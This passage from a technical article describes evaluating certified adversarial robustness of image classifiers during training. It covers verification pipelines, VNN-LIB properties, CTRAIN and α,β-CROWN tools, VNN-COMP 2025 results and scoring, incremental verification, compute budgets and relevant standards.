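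A control experiment supports this reading. Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar estimated margin. The network misclassified 23.80% of these images as the class that the reference network had ranked second. The attack corrected 99.16% of those mistakes, with smaller perturbations on average than for the canaries. High recovery is therefore normal for misclassified images near a decision boundary, whether or not their labels were planted.

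The recovery rate would be a poor way to rank checkpoints, because it can fall even when robustness does not improve. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller repeated the canaries in the training data. The recovery rate fell from 65.60% with one copy of each canary to 35.88% with ten, because the network had memorised the wrong labels more firmly. PGD accuracy on the test set also fell, from 51.44% to 49.46%.

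The audit is more useful for showing how unevenly robustness is spread across images. In a network trained for randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries, which were chosen for their weakness. A CROWN-IBP network showed a similar gap, with 0.0459 for ordinary images and 0.0090 for canaries in the ℓ∞ norm. Jung and Szyller found no successful recovery within any certified radius, so they found no case where a certificate was wrong, even among the canaries.

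Testing 500 canaries at eight radii took about 36 seconds, but choosing them required a reference network, which took about 80 minutes to train. The engineer also has to put false labels into the training data. Attacking a fixed group of correctly labelled held-out images with small margins would be a simpler way to follow vulnerable inputs during an ordinary run. Pan found that such images tended to lose their robustness first.

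### What a correct certificate says about security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", even when the proofs are correct. They mainly point out that an image can receive a certificate after an attacker has changed it. In the two-input network, an attacker who lowers x₂ from 0.5 to 0.1 gets a wrong answer. Its margin stays positive for every further change smaller than 0.15, so a verifier could certify the wrong answer. A user who sees a certificate of 0.1 beside the answer might take it as evidence that nobody tampered with the input.

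The choice of norm can also mislead users. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 is too small to cover the usual change of 8/255 to every colour value, which would take a radius of about 1.74. Cullen and colleagues say that certificates can also help an attacker by showing where not to search, and they recommend restricting access to certificates.

The best reply is that a certificate does rule out the threat it was computed for, but no other. Suppose a deployed system receives an image certified at radius ε, and the attacker could have changed it by at most ε in the same norm. The original image then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. In the two-input example, this guarantee does not apply, because the attacker moved the input by 0.4 and the wrong answer can be certified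 only within 0.15.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds under this assumption, and that partial protection is still an improvement. They doubt that real attackers will respect the limit, and they worry that users who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. This is a strong objection to advertising certified accuracy as a measure of security, but it matters less during training, when the engineer has the correct labels, knows that nobody has altered the test images and does not have to show the certificates to anyone.

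## Running certificates inside an evaluation pipeline

An engineer can evaluate a saved network by first running checks that take seconds, then running slower checks only on the images that remain unsettled. Free software automates most of this work, but the engineer still has to decide which checks to run at which stage of training.

### Exporting the network and the property

Verifiers from different teams share two file formats. ONNX stores the network, and VNN-LIB states conditions on its inputs and outputs. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the network is robust if no input satisfies the file. For the two-input network from the earlier sections at ε = 0.1, with Y_0 as the score of the correct class, the file reads:

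```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.6))
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

A verifier returns "sat" with an input that meets all these conditions, or "unsat" if there is none. Here the answer is "unsat", because the margin never falls below 0.3. The conditions for a CIFAR-10 image include two limits on each of 3,072 inputs, and a final condition that at least one of nine rival scores reaches the correct class's score. This example uses the older syntax; version 2.0 of the standard was announced on the *vnn-list* Google Group in December 2025.

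It is easy to specify the wrong radius at this step, because many networks expect normalised pixels, which the training code produces by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 2/255 in the original pixel becomes 8/255 in the network's input. If the property file allowed only 2/255, the verifier would certify a radius four times too small, and certified accuracy would look much too high. Another easy mistake is to export the network in training mode, in which batch normalisation behaves differently. Comparing the scores of the original and exported networks on a few images would reveal the wrong mode but not the wrong radius.

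### Attack, fast verifier, complete verifier

The table uses the MTL-IBP network from CTBENCH to show how the work is split among the stages. It scales the network's CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255 to 1,000 test images, using the ordinary accuracy of 78.82% listed by Kaulen et al.

| Stage | Images entering | Result | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward pass | 1,000 | 212 misclassified | 788 |
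| Attack | 788 | 111 broken | 677 |
| CROWN-IBP | 677 | 233 proved | 444 |
| Complete verifier | 444 | 411 proved | 33 |

The complete verifier has to examine fewer than half of the images. In practice it would receive slightly more than 444 images, because its own search for counterexamples found some of the 111 broken images.

This order suits image classifiers, but not every network. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* exports one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks to ONNX and checks a published property. It uses the settings that α,β-CROWN's developers chose for these networks, which skip the separate incomplete stage and run PGD later, with 10,000 restarts. The networks have only five inputs, so the verifier can split the input region into small boxes, where even simple bounds are tight. Halving the range of every input once gives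 32 boxes for these networks but would give 2^3072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs for such images.

MathWorks also notes that the method is complete only for networks whose nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs. For other networks, some images may stay undecided however long the verifier runs.

### Proved, broken or undecided

If the pipeline finds a counterexample for an image, the engineer should save it so that anyone can run it through the network again. For an undecided image, the engineer should record the reason, such as a timeout, a lack of memory or an unsupported layer, because a longer time limit helps only with timeouts.

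Undecided images count as not certified and stay in the total. The network above has 64.4% certified accuracy and 67.7% attack accuracy, with 3.3% of images undecided. Leaving those 33 images out of the total would raise certified accuracy to 66.6% without certifying any more images.

The report also needs the norm, the radius in original pixel units, the number of images, the time limit, the hardware and the verifier's version. Results for two checkpoints are comparable only if these match. For example, a verifier running on a faster GPU can certify more images within the same time limit.

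### Software for the routine steps

An engineer doesn't need to export the network during training, because auto_LiRPA, the bound library behind α,β-CROWN, works directly on PyTorch networks. The introductory script in auto_LiRPA's *Examples* loads a small convolutional network and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each output under an ℓ∞ perturbation. An engineer could call the same functions after every epoch, preferably to bound the margins between output scores instead of each score separately.

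RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* adds the rest of the workflow. It trains networks with IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP, evaluates them, and runs the two-stage hyperparameter search described earlier. According to its documentation, one command returns ordinary, certified and attack accuracy, trying several fast verifiers by default. The gap between certified and attack accuracy is the share of images left undecided. Another command runs α,β-CROWN, with a default limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Both commands automatically convert the radius to normalised pixels. CTRAIN can also save checkpoints at regular intervals, every ten epochs by default.

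CTRAIN's fast bounds and α,β-CROWN both rely on auto_LiRPA, so a bug like the one in its average-pooling code could affect both. An engineer can guard against this by exporting the final network and checking a sample of images with a verifier from another team.

### Which networks the verifiers can handle

The yearly competition VNN-COMP tests verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams entered in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports results for 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants voted to include, and nine extended ones. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

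α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 of about 2,700 regular instances with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five benchmarks, the last of them from the extended track.

| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Time limit (seconds) | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Classifier for sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 20 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
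| TinyImageNet | Residual network | 3.6 million | 100 | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 | 125 of 200 |

These shares differ from certified accuracies because they include counterexamples, and because the designers of the last three benchmarks removed images that a simple CROWN-type verifier could prove robust. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers had more undecided images than residual networks about 50 times their size. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 instances for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those instances allowed changes to only one pixel.

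On most ACAS Xu instances, α,β-CROWN took between six and nine seconds, of which about six were start-up time. Starting the program separately for each of 1,000 images would therefore add about 100 minutes of start-up time. Loading the network once and passing it many images is much faster. The organisers mention a batch mode as an idea for future competitions.

Wooding (2026) wrote in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the 2026 competition would follow similar procedures and that its results were scheduled to be presented in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July.

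### How the competition finds wrong verdicts

In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong verdict, and scored zero for an undecided instance. Guessing therefore raised its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses were right.

For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A tool that reports a violation must supply the offending input, and the organisers run that input through the network. If the violation is real, every tool that claimed a proof receives the penalty. A false proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

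Because of rounding errors, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on the organisers', so the organisers scored the results a second time with a tolerance of 0.000001. The number of wrong or unsupported verdicts on the regular benchmarks rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox, which samples inputs and may declare a property proved without a sound proof, accounted for 437 of the 495.

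The tolerance also reversed some rankings. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 proofs and no penalties, although α,β-CROWN proved only 100 instances and found counterexamples for 29. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140, the lowest of any tool. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it claimed so many proofs.

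The competition's version of SoundnessBench has a counterexample for every instance, so every proof on it is false. Under the strict rule, NeuralSAT still earned points for 12 such proofs and CORA for 18. The organisers say they will explore using known answers to score future competitions. An engineer faces the same problem when a counterexample's margin is almost zero. The cautious choice is to treat that image as not certified, even if the saved counterexample fails on another machine.

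### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Complete verification normally starts from scratch for each network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a method that instead uses the proof for one network to guide verification of a slightly changed one.

Branch and bound produces a tree of splits whose leaves are the cases that a bound settled. IVAN saves this tree and uses it as follows.

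1. Remove splits that barely improved the bound for the old network.
2. Compute new bounds at the remaining leaves, using the new weights.
3. Split any leaf that is still unsettled, favouring ReLUs that worked well before.

IVAN produces a full proof because it computes all the bounds it uses on the new network itself. Incremental randomised smoothing instead carries over part of the old certificate, along with its probability of error.

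A tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes, so starting from the leaves avoids just under half of the bound computations. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, this reduces the number of computations from nine to five, and removing a weak split reduces it to three.

"Incremental Verification of Neural Networks" tested IVAN on networks before and after quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory and computation. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times for the aircraft networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Most of the benefit came from hard cases, and some easy ones became slightly slower. The baseline solved linear programs on a CPU, so the speed-up might be different for a GPU verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

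Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random. The table gives IVAN's speed-up over starting again, and values below 1 mean that IVAN was slower.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
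| CIFAR-10, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

They did not test successive training checkpoints, but a rough calculation suggests when the method might help. Adam, a common optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps. If each step is randomly up or down, a weight moves by about 20 (√391) times the learning rate over the epoch. At CTRAIN's default rate of 0.0005, this is 0.01, or about 24% of a typical initial weight in a layer with 1,152 inputs. After two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, the movement would be only 0.24% of that initial weight.

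Early checkpoints probably differ too much from one another for IVAN to help, while late ones may be similar enough. Training changes weights in a consistent direction as well as at random, so only a test could confirm either guess. Even if IVAN made verification 2.4 times faster, a 13-hour run would still take more than five hours. The most promising use is the one Ugare and colleagues tested, which is verifying a finished network and then its quantised version.

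Other recent methods reuse work between similar queries on the same network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the leaves of one search as the starting point for the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of ReLU states that a search has ruled out. These stored combinations could help an engineer who checks one image at several radii, because a combination that cannot cause an error in a large ball cannot cause one in a smaller ball inside it. But the same combination might cause an error after the weights change, so the stored combinations are not valid for the next checkpoint.

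### A budget for 200 epochs

Suppose an engineer trains a CIFAR-10 classifier for 200 epochs and holds out 1,000 images for monitoring. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so it is counted as two here, although it was counted as one in earlier sections. Ordinary training on the other 49,000 images takes the equivalent of 29 million forward passes, and adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes 323 million.

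| Check after every epoch | Forward passes per image | Total for 200 epochs | Share of ordinary training | Share of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | 400,000 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 20-step PGD | 61 | 12.2 million | 41% | 4% |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies | 1,000 | 200 million | 680% | 62% |

Complete verification has no fixed number of passes. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks took an average of 47 seconds per image to verify. At that rate, 1,000 images take 13 hours per checkpoint, and checking all 200 epochs would take 109 days on one GPU.

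The best check to run every epoch depends on the training method. In adversarial training, PGD is the better choice because it adds 4% to the computation and IBP would probably certify nothing. In IBP training, an IBP check adds less than 1%. Also running 20-step PGD every fifth epoch adds another 4% and makes a rise in certified accuracy easier to interpret.

| Stage | After certified training | After adversarial training |
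|---|---|---|
| Every epoch | Ordinary accuracy, IBP accuracy and IBP loss | Ordinary accuracy and PGD accuracy |
| Every tenth epoch | IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN in turn | PGD with several restarts |
| Best two or three checkpoints | Complete verification with a 100-second limit, and AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
| Before release | Complete verification on fresh images, and attacks on the deployed network | AutoAttack on fresh images, and complete verification of a small sample |

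Complete verification of three candidates takes about six hours with a 100-second limit. For a smoothed classifier, an engineer could certify 300 images every tenth epoch, using 1,000 noisy copies of each, which takes 6 million passes in total.

Before release, verifying more images may be more useful than allowing more time per image. In 13 hours, the engineer can verify 1,000 images with a 1,000-second limit or about 6,300 with a 100-second limit. At a certified accuracy of 64%, the larger sample reduces the standard error from 1.5 percentage points to 0.6. The shorter limit can only lower the certified accuracy.

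### Standards and law

ISO/IEC 24029-2, the main international standard, was published in 2023 and explains how to choose and apply formal methods, including verifiers of the kind described here, to assess a neural network's robustness. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it, and it sets no universal minimum for certified accuracy. The EU's AI Act does not make proofs compulsory either.

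Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and providers must take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not specify a perturbation radius or a method of proof, so attack results and certificates can both serve as evidence. It also covers poisoned training data and other attacks that a robustness certificate does not address.

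In the VNN-COMP report, Collins Aerospace explains that machine learning must be designed and verified with high-assurance methods before it can be approved for safety-critical aircraft functions. The company's benchmark uses networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some of the properties to be verified concern robustness to input changes, while others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the sensor readings change.
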